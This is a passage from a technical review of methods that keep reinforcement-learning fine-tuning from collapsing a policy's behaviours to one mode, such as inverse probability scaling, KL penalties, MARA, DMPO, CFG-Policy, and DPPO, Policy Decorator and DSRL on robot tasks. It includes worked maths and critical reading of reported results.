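In the example, R is 2. A's score is constant at first, while B's rises at a rate of 0.4 and C's falls at the same rate. The log-ratio of A to B therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.4, ten times as fast as it grew before. The policy ends with A and B at 50% each.

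A drawback of IPS is that mediocre outcomes also keep some of the probability. If C had a reward of 0.5 for partial success, IPS would still give it 20% of the probability, and the average reward would be 0.9 instead of 1. If one outcome had a reward of 1 and a hundred others had 0.1 each, the best one would get only 9% of the probability. The method suits tasks in which failures get no reward and all successes get about the same reward. In the route example, the short route would get 57% of the probability and the long one 43%.

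In practice, the program doesn't know the probabilities exactly. IPS-GRPO, the version that Sinha and colleagues tested, estimates them as follows.

1. The policy makes a group of attempts, for example eight.
2. The program identifies the outcome of each attempt. Suppose it counts A five times, B twice and C once.
3. It divides each reward by the share of its outcome in the group. Each A now earns 8/5 = 1.6 and each B earns 8/2 = 4, while C still earns 0. A lower limit on the share prevents extreme values.
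4. It runs a normal GRPO update with these rewards. Their average is 2, so each B has a positive advantage of 2 and each A a negative one of 0.4, even though A succeeded.

If B is missing from the group, nothing in the update favours it, so the method cannot bring back a mode that the policy has stopped producing.

Lochab and colleagues propose a correction that redistributes credit only among correct outcomes. It adds a penalty, with weight τ, for dividing probability unevenly among them, so partial successes don't automatically get a share. In the three-outcome example, following the ordinary gradient of their objective changes the log-ratio of A to B at the rate (q_A − q_B)(1 − τ − Z), where Z is the success rate and q is an outcome's share of the successes. With their setting of τ = 0.2, the gap widens while the success rate is below 80% and narrows above that. On one set of 30 competition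 maths problems, their method raised the share solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points, or three problems.

### Tests of inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues first used grids on which a program moves one step at a time and chooses where to stop. The reward depends on the final cell and is highest in four symmetrical areas in two dimensions, or 16 in four dimensions. They compared IPS-GRPO with GRPO and with FlowRL, an earlier method that is also designed to match probabilities to rewards. In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one area, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. The distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003 for IPS-GRPO and 0.028 for each of the others. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

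Another grid had two equally rewarded end points, one with 35 paths leading to it and the other with 7. GRPO found both early in training but ended up at the first nearly every time. Its entropy bonus may have contributed, because choosing evenly among all 42 paths would lead to the first end point 83% of the time. IPS-GRPO reached both about equally often, but it still settled on a few paths to each because it counts only where an attempt ends. A robot trained this way to reach two goals could still reach both but lose most of its routes to them.

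The next test used a language model with 4 billion parameters and HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each trained model found when sampled repeatedly, averaged over five seeds.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of observations | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
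| Logical formulas that fit given inputs and outputs | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, but without a score for the model before reward training, we can't tell how many of the missing answers GRPO removed and how many the model had never produced. The gains also don't show what share of each model's answers was valid, so accuracy could have fallen unnoticed. The causal-graph result is the best of 15 combinations of group size and lower limit. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2% and didn't improve steadily as groups grew. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO was barely better than GRPO.

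In the last test, a model generated drug molecules, and a program scored them for properties such as predicted binding to a viral protein and ease of synthesis. With 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 different molecules that scored above 0.80, while REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for this task, found 5,695. Above 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. In a harder version limited to certain chemical reactions and 5,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80, while REINVENT averaged one.

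It's unclear how much of this improvement came from the scaling. If all 64 molecules in a batch are different, each has a share of 1/64, so IPS multiplies every reward by the same number. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels that number. A comparison with plain GRPO would have isolated the effect of the scaling, but Sinha and colleagues didn't include one.

The same problem would arise with robot trajectories, which are almost never identical. IPS requires outcomes that a program can recognise and count, so someone would first have to write a rule for grouping trajectories, like the one Longhini and colleagues use to label 24 routes. Sinha and colleagues add that their method does not directly apply to PPO with a learned critic, the usual choice in these robot experiments. They also say that handling rewards given throughout an episode would need further work.

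## Holding the policy close to its pretrained version

The usual safeguard against losing behaviours is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its pretrained version. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Here y stands for an outcome, such as a route. If π₀ is the pretrained policy, π is the policy in training and R(y) is the reward, training maximises

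J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

A larger β makes it more expensive to move away from the pretrained policy.

### The best policy under the penalty

One policy, π*, maximises this objective:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives R(y) = β[log π*(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z], and put the result into J. The terms with π₀ cancel, leaving

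J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. Training with the penalty therefore means matching a target distribution. In that target, the ratio between two outcomes a and b is

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

If both outcomes earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so a pretrained policy that goes left nine times as often as right keeps that ratio at any β. If the policy instead starts with an equal split, but going left earns 1.0 and going right earns 0.9, the ratio of left to right becomes 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

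*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every action available to the pretrained policy keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but that probability can be too small to preserve a behaviour in practice, as when a robot goes right only once in 22,000 attempts.

The penalty works best when successes have similar rewards and failures have much lower ones. In the earlier example, the short route has a reward of 0.366 and the long one 0.271, and the pretrained policy might choose the long one far more often.

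| β | Short route | Long route | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 77% | 1.4% |
| 0.03 | 73% | 27% | below 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.07% | practically 0 |

At β = 0.03, the best policy almost never fails and still uses both routes. Lowering β to 0.01 makes failures negligible, but the best policy no longer uses the long route.

### When the best policy has only one mode

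In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that common settings make the target distribution nearly unimodal, so even perfect training would produce a collapsed policy. They call a target multimodal only if all high-reward outcomes have a high probability. With β = 0.001, a common choice for language models, if two answers are equally likely under the pretrained policy but their rewards differ by 0.1, the target makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two correct answers have equal rewards but one is rare under the pretrained policy, it stays rare relative to the common one, and lowering β does not help.

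They also calculate the β at which two outcomes become equally likely, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in the logarithms of the pretrained probabilities. For the two routes above, this is 0.095/ln 9, or about 0.043. With a larger β, the route that was more likely under the pretrained policy stays more likely, while with a smaller one, the route with the higher return becomes more likely.

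When behaviours earn equal rewards, the objective's target is no more lopsided between them than the pretrained policy, so the objective preserves an existing imbalance without making it worse. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, illustrate this with 100 actions, half of which earn the same reward and form two separate groups. GRPO kept both groups at every positive KL penalty weight β they tried.

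GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target gives all good outcomes the same probability. The program chooses a threshold τ for a good reward and an anchor z, the good outcome with the highest pretrained probability. It then replaces the reward of every good outcome y with

R(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)).

Rewards below the threshold stay the same. Suppose the pretrained policy chooses between two routes in a 9 to 1 ratio, both routes have a reward of 1, and β = 0.1. The rarer route's reward then rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 1.22. This exactly offsets its lower pretrained probability, so the target distribution gives each route a probability of 50%.

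MARA needs no mode labels, but it equalises individual outcomes rather than modes. On the earlier grid with two end points, the policy would therefore still end more often at the one with more paths leading to it. MARA also needs the pretrained probability of each outcome, which is hard to compute for a diffusion policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had preferred from the start. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often. The target favours 1, so chance and the training dynamics must have contributed to the runs with the ordinary penalty that settled on 2.

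In a test on open-ended questions, MARA with a forward-KL penalty (explained below) averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per question, compared with 4.0 for the model before reward training and 3.9 for RLOO, the training method that MARA modified. MARA with the standard penalty averaged 4.1, a difference well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 under every method. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, but no more structurally distinct groups.

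### Forward and reverse KL

The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), is called the reverse KL and averages over outcomes that the current policy produces. The forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over outcomes that the pretrained policy produces, so it becomes very large when the current policy loses one of the pretrained policy's modes. If the pretrained policy goes left and right equally often and the current policy goes left 99% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the current policy never goes right, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite.

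Collapse under reverse KL carries a penalty, although *TMPO* (2026) describes it as having none. The missing mode's own term in the sum is zero, but the total KL is still 0.69. With β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.007 in reward, so even a slightly better route can make up for it.

The common textbook rule that reverse KL seeks modes and forward KL covers them applies when a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one. If a single bell curve must fit a target with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL puts it on one peak and minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. A distribution flexible enough to match the target can bring either divergence to zero, and in a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, minimising either one recovered both peaks. Whether such a distribution ends up with several modes then depends on whether the target has them.

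Changing the direction of the penalty also changes the target. With a forward-KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy as

π(y) = βπ₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an equal pretrained split and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the ratios between the better and the worse route are as follows.

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
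|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 200 |

At β = 0.01, the forward penalty leaves the worse route with 4.8% of the probability, enough for it to appear in testing. In this example, the direction of the penalty makes a large difference once the reward gap is well above β, although GX-Chen and colleagues say mode coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the pretrained probabilities. With equal rewards, neither penalty changes the pretrained ratio between the routes.

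More variety is not always useful. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL gave better results than forward KL on maths problems, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task required.

A penalty's name can also be misleading, as Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient*. The formula GRPO normally uses correctly estimates the value of the reverse KL, but its gradient is that of the forward KL. They also replace the fixed pretrained policy in the penalty with a moving average of recent policies, which improved results on maths problems. However, this can make modes harder to keep because it weakens the pull towards the pretrained policy. If the reference moved to the new best policy ten times, a penalty with β = 0.1 would end up with the same target as one with a fixed reference and β = 0.01.

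### Can reverse KL leave old modes alone?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reverse KL can preserve existing behaviour better than forward KL. In its simulation, the ideal distribution has two bell-shaped modes, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one for the task to be learned. Forward-KL training uses samples from the new target mode, as imitation does, while reverse-KL training uses samples from the policy itself, as in reinforcement learning.

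When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old mode to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. When the policy started with two bell curves, reverse KL instead preserved the old mode better. It moved the spare curve to the new target and left the old mode largely intact, while forward KL took probability from the old mode and reduced the policy's overlap with it by 0.12.

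In this simulation the ideal distribution includes the old mode. Reverse KL can leave such a mode intact, but it does not protect a mode that has almost no probability under the target, such as the long route at β = 0.01.

Chen and colleagues also trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that reinforcement learning reduced performance on other tasks less than imitation did. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so they attribute the smaller loss to training on the policy's own samples. But they measured accuracy on other tasks, and a model can keep that accuracy while losing alternative solutions to the task it is trained on.

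### Targets that a policy cannot represent

The target is particularly simple when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that lowering β brings the target closer to the pretrained policy with all failures removed and the proportions among successes unchanged. The natural gradient also ends up at this policy in the three-outcome example. A high success rate doesn't require a very small β. Raising the rate from 10% to 90% requires β = 0.23, and β = 0.1 would raise it to 99.96%.

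A real policy may be unable to match this target. Dymetman's example uses sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that are valid if the first and last digits are equal. The policy chooses the last digit based only on the middle one. The pretrained model produces all nine valid sequences, and about 35% of its samples are valid. After training with β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

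Dymetman attributes the collapse to the policy's inability to represent the target. This explains the loss of six sequences, because a policy of this kind that is always right can produce at most three, one for each middle digit. It doesn't explain the drop from three to one. A policy that picks any digit and uses it in all three positions is always right, and producing all three such sequences in their pretrained proportions incurs a smaller KL penalty than producing only 000. Gradient ascent therefore did not find a better policy that was available.

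Dymetman also found that a policy trained from the pretrained model with a very small β collapsed, even though it could represent the target exactly. Starting instead from a solution found with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so lowering β in stages may be safer than starting with a low value.

Robot policies have a similar limitation. Datres and colleagues proved that a smooth map from noise to actions must produce some invalid actions between separate modes. Suppose a pretrained policy goes left in 49.5% of attempts, right in 49.5% and into the bar in 1%, and that it can avoid the bar completely only by giving up one route. With β = 0.01, keeping both routes scores 0.990 after the penalty and dropping one scores 0.993, so collapse is favoured even though both routes earn the same reward. With β = 0.1, keeping both still scores 0.990, but dropping one scores 0.930.

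### Matching a group of attempts

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) as a practical approximation of forward KL. Computing the forward KL to an ideal distribution would require samples from that distribution, so DMPO compares probabilities only within a group of attempts the policy has already made.

Each attempt i gets a target share proportional to exp(rᵢ/α), where rᵢ is its reward and α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. The method calculates the policy's own share for each attempt from the average log-probability of its tokens (word pieces). It then adds the mean squared difference between the target shares and the policy's shares to the normal GRPO loss. Li and colleagues use the squared difference because the forward KL can produce extremely large updates when an attempt is very unlikely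 under the policy.

The experiments applied the method to models with 7 billion parameters, mainly on hard optimisation problems such as finding a short tour through several cities. The quality score compares each valid answer with a conventional solver's answer and is zero for invalid answers.

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problems in text, quality | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Optimisation problems with images, quality | 38.4% | 43.1% |
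| Six maths benchmarks, average accuracy | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| Seven visual reasoning benchmarks, average accuracy | 36.8% | 37.1% |

On the image problems, distribution matching without the GRPO loss scored 38.5%, about the same as GRPO alone, so the improvement came from combining the two.

Li and colleagues infer diversity from solution quality in these comparisons and do not count distinct solutions, so their evidence of more modes is only indirect. They also report lower entropy under DMPO than under GRPO, which they interpret as more structured reasoning.

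The claim that DMPO covers modes is also weaker than it sounds. Like inverse probability scaling, DMPO cannot bring back a mode that is missing from the group. Its averaging over tokens also exaggerates differences in reward. With α = 1, a perfect match for two 400-token answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would require their average log-probabilities to differ by 0.1, making the better answer e⁴⁰ times as likely. Li and colleagues say that a perfect match would make the policy sample in proportion to exp(r/α), which would make the better answer only 1.1 times as likely.

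### Keeping one branch frozen

A different approach is to leave the pretrained network unchanged and train a second one alongside it. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, combine two diffusion or flow policies while they generate an action. Both networks receive the same noisy action at every step, and the program mixes their predictions v_A and v_B:

v = (1 − w)v_A + wv_B.

The mixture determines the next, less noisy action, which both networks then take as their next input. The method takes its name from classifier-free guidance, a technique for steering image generators.

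Mixing during generation differs from averaging two finished actions, which could send the arm between two good routes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, giving equal weight to finished actions from both policies cut the return from 11,166 to 883. For diffusion policies, mixing the predictions approximately multiplies the two distributions, giving probabilities proportional to

π_A(a | s)^(1−w) × π_B(a | s)^w.

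Suppose the frozen branch goes left and right equally often, the trained branch goes left 99% of the time, and both have equal weight. The combined policy then favours left by √99, or about 10 to 1, so it goes right about 9% of the time. If the trained branch goes right only once in a million attempts, the combined policy does so about once in a thousand. Freezing one branch therefore makes a collapse less severe but cannot prevent it, because further training of the other branch can still push a mode's probability towards zero.

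Ding and colleagues use the method in two ways, one of which is to train a policy from scratch. They combine a trainable branch with a frozen exploration policy, already trained with rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. The combined policy collects the data, and the task reward updates the trainable branch. The final evaluation runs only that branch, so the frozen policy adds no variety to the finished policy.

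One method fine-tunes a pretrained robot model by freezing the original and training a copy of it with PPO. The finished policy runs both. The paper's main equation for this case applies the weight w to the frozen original, but its algorithm applies w to the trained copy, so the same value of w could mean a strong or a weak influence from the pretrained model.

When training from scratch, w can also be adjusted automatically. The method searches for a weight that gives high predicted returns while keeping the combined policy at least a minimum distance from the reward-trained branch. On HalfCheetah, this outperformed fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.98, though tuning w by hand for a particular task can still work better.

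The tests of training from scratch used five walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and two existing training methods, QSM and QVPO. The table gives average returns over five runs, without and with the frozen exploration branch.

| Task | QSM | QVPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,020 → 6,218 | 11,166 → 12,990 |
| Walker2d | 2,041 → 2,349 | 5,220 → 5,692 |
| Ant | −24 → 1,425 | 7,129 → 7,374 |
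| Humanoid | 5,922 → 6,094 | 6,612 → 7,041 |
| Hopper | 2,753 → 3,101 | 3,727 → 3,871 |

The average improved in every case, but several gains were small compared with the variation between runs. For QVPO on HalfCheetah, the gain was 1,824 and the standard deviation without the extra branch was 5,076.

The fine-tuning tests compared the success rates of ordinary PPO and CFG-Policy on four tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark, some needing one arm and others both. The pretrained models were π₀ and π₀.₅, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

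| Task | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust Bottle | 82.8% → 98.4% | 89.1% → 92.2% |
| Pick Dual Bottles | 43.8% → 57.8% | 12.5% → 15.6% |
| Rotate QR Code | 34.4% → 42.2% | 7.8% → 10.9% |
| Grab Roller | 92.2% → 93.8% | 100% → 100% |

All these rates are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 attempts per test. If so, each of the three improvements for π₀.₅ amounts to two more successes.

Ding and colleagues present the method as a way to retain behavioural diversity, but these tests measure only returns and success rates. They could have counted modes in at least one task, Rotate QR Code, because Zhang and colleagues had already distinguished four ways of doing it. Without such a count before and after fine-tuning, a rise in success from 34.4% to 42.2% could mean either that the policy kept several ways of turning the sign or that it became more reliable at one.

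## What three standard fine-tuning methods did in six control tasks

Engineers commonly fine-tune a diffusion policy on reward in one of three ways. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO; Ren, Lidard et al., 2024) changes the network's weights. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu et al., 2024) freezes the network and trains a much smaller one to correct its actions. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto et al., 2025) introduces diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), which also freezes the network but learns which latent noise to feed into it.

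All three methods raise success rates, but none includes a reward for keeping several modes. Longhini and colleagues ran them on six simulated tasks and counted the modes that remained. Every method kept both modes in the easiest robot task, but in each of the other five, at least one method lost modes.

### DPPO: training the denoising steps

A diffusion policy gives no simple formula for an action's probability, so Ren and colleagues treat every denoising step as a decision of its own. At each step, the network takes the robot's state and the current noisy chunk and computes a mean μ. The sampler then draws the next, cleaner chunk a from a bell curve with that mean and a preset standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of its probability is

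−‖a − μ‖² / 2σ²,

so PPO can handle a denoising step like any other action.

The robot gets a reward only after carrying out the finished chunk. If the return is higher than the critic's estimate, the update makes the denoising steps that produced the chunk more probable, giving less weight to the earlier, noisier steps. With a factor of 0.9 per step, for example, the step ten places before the last gets 35% as much weight as the last.

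These chains of decisions can be very long. Yuan and colleagues calculate that a task with 200 actions and 100 denoising steps per action would give one reward every 20,000 steps. Ren and colleagues shorten the chain by training only the last few denoising steps and leaving the earlier ones to a frozen copy of the network, or by using a faster sampler with as few as five steps. On Transport, a two-armed simulated task that they consider very hard for reinforcement learning, DPPO succeeded in more than 90% of attempts.

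Another test of DPPO used the Avoiding task, with demonstrations of two routes at a time, but rewarded only the topmost route. In the first round of fine-tuning, DPPO tried many paths close to the demonstrated ones, whereas a policy with ordinary Gaussian noise explored in a less structured way. This is evidence about exploration at the start of training, but it can't show whether DPPO keeps both routes, because the reward required the policy to give one up.

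### Policy Decorator: correcting the action

Policy Decorator trains a residual policy, a small network whose output the program adds to the frozen policy's action:

action = frozen policy's action + α tanh(u).

Here u is the small network's raw output. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the correction stays between −α and α. Yuan and colleagues set α between 0.03 and 0.8, depending on the task. They also raise the probability of applying the correction steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Without these limits, random corrections pushed the robot off course so often that it rarely earned a reward to learn from.

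Yuan and colleagues say that a small correction typically preserves several modes. Suppose the frozen policy's actions form two bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding an independent correction with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the centres to −0.9 and +1.1 and widens each curve's standard deviation to √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22. The two peaks remain clearly separate. They would merge only if each curve's standard deviation reached 1, half the distance between the centres, which would take a correction with about ten times the standard deviation.

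As a check, they sampled 1,000 actions in one state of a block-stacking task. The actions formed two groups both before and after the correction. The frozen policy in this check was a Behavior Transformer, which picks an action from learned clusters, rather than a diffusion policy.

However, the check covers only a single moment of a trajectory, but a mode depends on the whole of it. Suppose a frozen policy passes a bar on the left whenever the hand is left of centre. Corrections too small to turn a left step into a right step could still nudge the hand rightwards at each early step until it crosses the centre. The frozen policy would then take the right-hand route by itself, and the left-hand route would disappear.

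### DSRL: choosing the noise

DSRL uses a sampler that adds no fresh noise. A steering policy picks the starting noise w for the current state, and the frozen network turns w into an action. The learning algorithm treats the frozen network as part of the environment and w as the action. The method needs no access to the network's weights, so it would also work with a model available only through an online interface.

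Wagenmaker and colleagues use the fact that different noise values often lead to nearly the same action. Their main version of DSRL trains one critic to score actions and a second to predict, for any noise value, the score the first would give the resulting action. The robot can then learn how good a noise value is without having tried it. A related version raised a real robot arm's success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 out of 10 attempts to 9 out of 10, after about 40 practice episodes.

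Their paper presents the ability to steer actions towards a desired mode as a strength, but they do not measure how many modes remain afterwards. They warn that a policy trained on very narrow data may give the steering policy too few options. But in their test, a policy trained on demonstrations from operators of all skill levels, which covered more ways of doing the task, was no easier to improve than one trained on a narrower set.

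A simple case shows how steering can remove a mode. Suppose the noise w is a single number, and the frozen policy goes left when w is negative and right when it is positive. Drawing w from a standard Gaussian splits the routes equally. If the steering policy draws w from a Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot goes left only 2.3% of the time. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 0.003%. Favouring one side can also earn more reward, because noise near zero may produce an action between the two routes, which hits the bar. A single Gaussian can avoid that region only by moving to one side of it.

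*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) also attributes the problem to DSRL's replacement of the original noise distribution. Its method draws noise as usual and learns only a correction to it, which depends on both the state and the noise drawn. The paper reports less mode collapse and more varied actions than with replacement. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) instead searches for one fixed noise vector to use in every state. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the policy can then produce only one action in each state.

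### How the comparison worked

Longhini and colleagues pretrained a diffusion policy for each task and fine-tuned it with each method. They ran every experiment with three random seeds and evaluated each policy in 1,024 episodes. The coverage figures below are averages over the three runs, so they can be fractions.

DPPO appears in two versions. One uses a fast sampler with two denoising steps and trains both steps. The other uses the full denoising chain, with fresh noise at each step, and trains the last ten steps.

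These tests differ from those in the original papers in ways that could affect the results. Longhini and colleagues trained everything with PPO, while Policy Decorator and DSRL mainly used soft actor-critic, a method that reuses old experience and adds a bonus for random actions. Their residual network also takes the frozen policy's proposed action as input, although Yuan and colleagues usually got better results without it. They tuned the size limit on the corrections partly to preserve the original actions, which gave the residual policy an advantage when the methods were compared on diversity.

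### Four goals on a plane

In the simplest task, a point starts at the centre of a plane and moves a short distance at each step. The reward has four equally high peaks, and an episode succeeds if the point comes close enough to any of them. The pretrained policy had learned from demonstrations to reach all four.

Before fine-tuning, Longhini and colleagues rotated the peaks around the centre by π/8 (22.5°) or π/4 (45°), so the demonstrated paths no longer led to them. The smaller rotation moved each peak by 39% of its distance from the centre, and the larger by 77%.

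| Method | Goals covered, 22.5° | Mode entropy, 22.5° | Goals covered, 45° | Mode entropy, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual policy | 4 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Steering (DSRL) | 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| DPPO, 2 steps | 2.33 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 0.02 |
| DPPO, 10 steps | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

Every method covered fewer goals after the larger rotation. At 22.5°, steering succeeded in all episodes, always at a single goal. At 45°, its average success was 33%, and the spread between runs is consistent with one run always reaching the same goal and two never reaching any. Changing the noise fed to a frozen policy can select among the actions it has learned but can't easily produce new ones.

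The residual policy probably lost two goals at 45° because of where the new goals lay. If the goals are evenly spaced, each new one is midway between two old ones, so corrections could bend the paths to two neighbouring old goals towards the same new goal. This would leave two destinations instead of four.

DPPO with two steps succeeded in every episode after both rotations, so its success rate does not reflect the loss of behaviours. Its coverage of 1.67 goals at 45° also overstates what it kept, because coverage counts a goal as kept if the policy nearly always succeeds when it heads there, however rarely it does so. The entropy of 0.02 means that, in the runs that still covered a second goal, the policy went there in only about 1% of episodes.

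### Five robot tasks

Reach, the task with a ball behind a bar, has two routes. In Lift, an arm has to stand a peg upright and can grasp it at either end. Avoid is the obstacle task with 24 routes. A motion planner produced 1,000 demonstrations for each of these three tasks.

The fourth task uses ANYmal, a four-legged robot that has to walk to any one of four goals by controlling 12 joints. The demonstrations came from four policies, each trained to reach one goal. The last task is Franka Kitchen, where an arm has to complete three of four chores: opening a microwave, moving a kettle, turning on a burner and switching on a light. Longhini and colleagues count each ordered choice of three chores as a mode, so the task has 24 modes (4 × 3 × 2).

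The table shows the success rate followed by the number of modes covered.

| Task (modes) | Pretrained | Residual | Steering | DPPO, 2 steps | DPPO, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (2) | 32%, 0 | 100%, 2 | 98%, 2 | 93%, 2 | 99%, 2 |
| Lift (2) | 14%, 0 | 100%, 1 | 78%, 0.67 | 99%, 1 | 100%, 1 |
| Avoid (24) | 94%, 20 | 98%, 1 | 100%, 2 | 100%, 6.33 | 100%, 1 |
| ANYmal (4) | 41%, 0 | 98%, 3.67 | 100%, 1 | 99%, 1.33 | 100%, 1.67 |
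| Kitchen (24) | 0%, 0 | 100%, 1 | 99%, 1 | 56%, 0.67 | 100%, 1 |

A pretrained policy with a coverage of 0 can still have modes, because coverage counts only those that reach the 80% threshold. Mode entropy is more informative here because it also includes failed attempts.

| Task | Pretrained | Residual | Steering | DPPO, 2 steps | DPPO, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
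| Lift | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Avoid | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| ANYmal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Kitchen | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

On **Reach**, fine-tuning roughly tripled the success rate, and the policies kept using both routes under every method. Longhini and colleagues note that the arm can go to either side only at the start of an episode and is then committed. DPPO with two steps still favoured one route heavily in some runs. Its average entropy of 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17.

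**Lift.** After fine-tuning, the residual policy and both versions of DPPO almost always grasped the peg at the same end, while steering still used both ends about equally. Steering's coverage of 0.67 understates this balance because its mode-averaged success of 78% is just below the 80% threshold. But steering was the only method that hadn't mastered the task. Longer training might have removed one of its grasps, because in the three-outcome example the rarer success lost most of its probability after the policy had nearly stopped failing.

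Steering's high entropy could also come partly from the varying position of the peg, for example if the policy always grasped the nearer end.

**Avoid** had the largest loss. The pretrained policy already succeeded 94% of the time and covered 20 of the 24 routes, but it used them unevenly, with the same entropy as a policy that uses about seven routes equally often. Fine-tuning raised success by at most six percentage points and cut coverage to between 1 and 6.33 routes. DPPO with two steps kept the most routes, but its entropy of 0.13 corresponds to about one and a half equally used routes, so it rarely used most of the routes it kept.

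Ten-step DPPO froze the first half of the denoising chain, and the policy still ended with one route. Freezing these early, noisy steps, where a sample begins to drift towards a mode, was therefore not enough to preserve the other modes.

**ANYmal.** The residual policy kept all four goals in two runs and three goals in the third run. Steering kept only one goal in every run, including when Longhini and colleagues trained with noisy sensor readings or with one leg joint locked. Locking the joint cut the pretrained policy's success rate to 5%. Steering raised it to 98% by making the robot walk to the same goal every time.

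**Kitchen.** The pretrained policy was already narrow. It never completed three chores, and the only pairs it completed were kettle then burner, microwave then burner, and microwave then kettle. Its entropy of 0.33 corresponds to about three equally common modes out of 24. Ren and colleagues also had trouble with this dataset, whose demonstrations are incomplete, and found that even a diffusion policy had difficulty capturing their variety. Most of the 24 sequences were missing before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have removed them. It did remove the sequences that start with the microwave. All the fine-tuned policies that succeeded did the kettle, the burner and the light, in that order.

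The mode counts depend on hand-written rules that assign each trajectory to a mode. The rules are simple to apply when a robot has walked to one of four goals, but less so when it has failed. In Lift, 86% of the pretrained policy's episodes failed, so its entropy of 0.97 mostly reflects how the rule classified unsuccessful grasps. In Kitchen, the pretrained entropy comes entirely from episodes that completed fewer than three chores. The comparison of modes before and after fine-tuning is most reliable in Avoid, where the pretrained policy nearly always succeeded.

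### How far the reward explains the losses

Longhini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning destroys more modes as the reward moves away from the demonstrated behaviour and becomes more uneven across modes. The plane results support the first half, since coverage fell for all four methods when the rotation doubled. But they don't report a run with the goals left in place, so it's unclear how many modes the methods would have lost without any mismatch.

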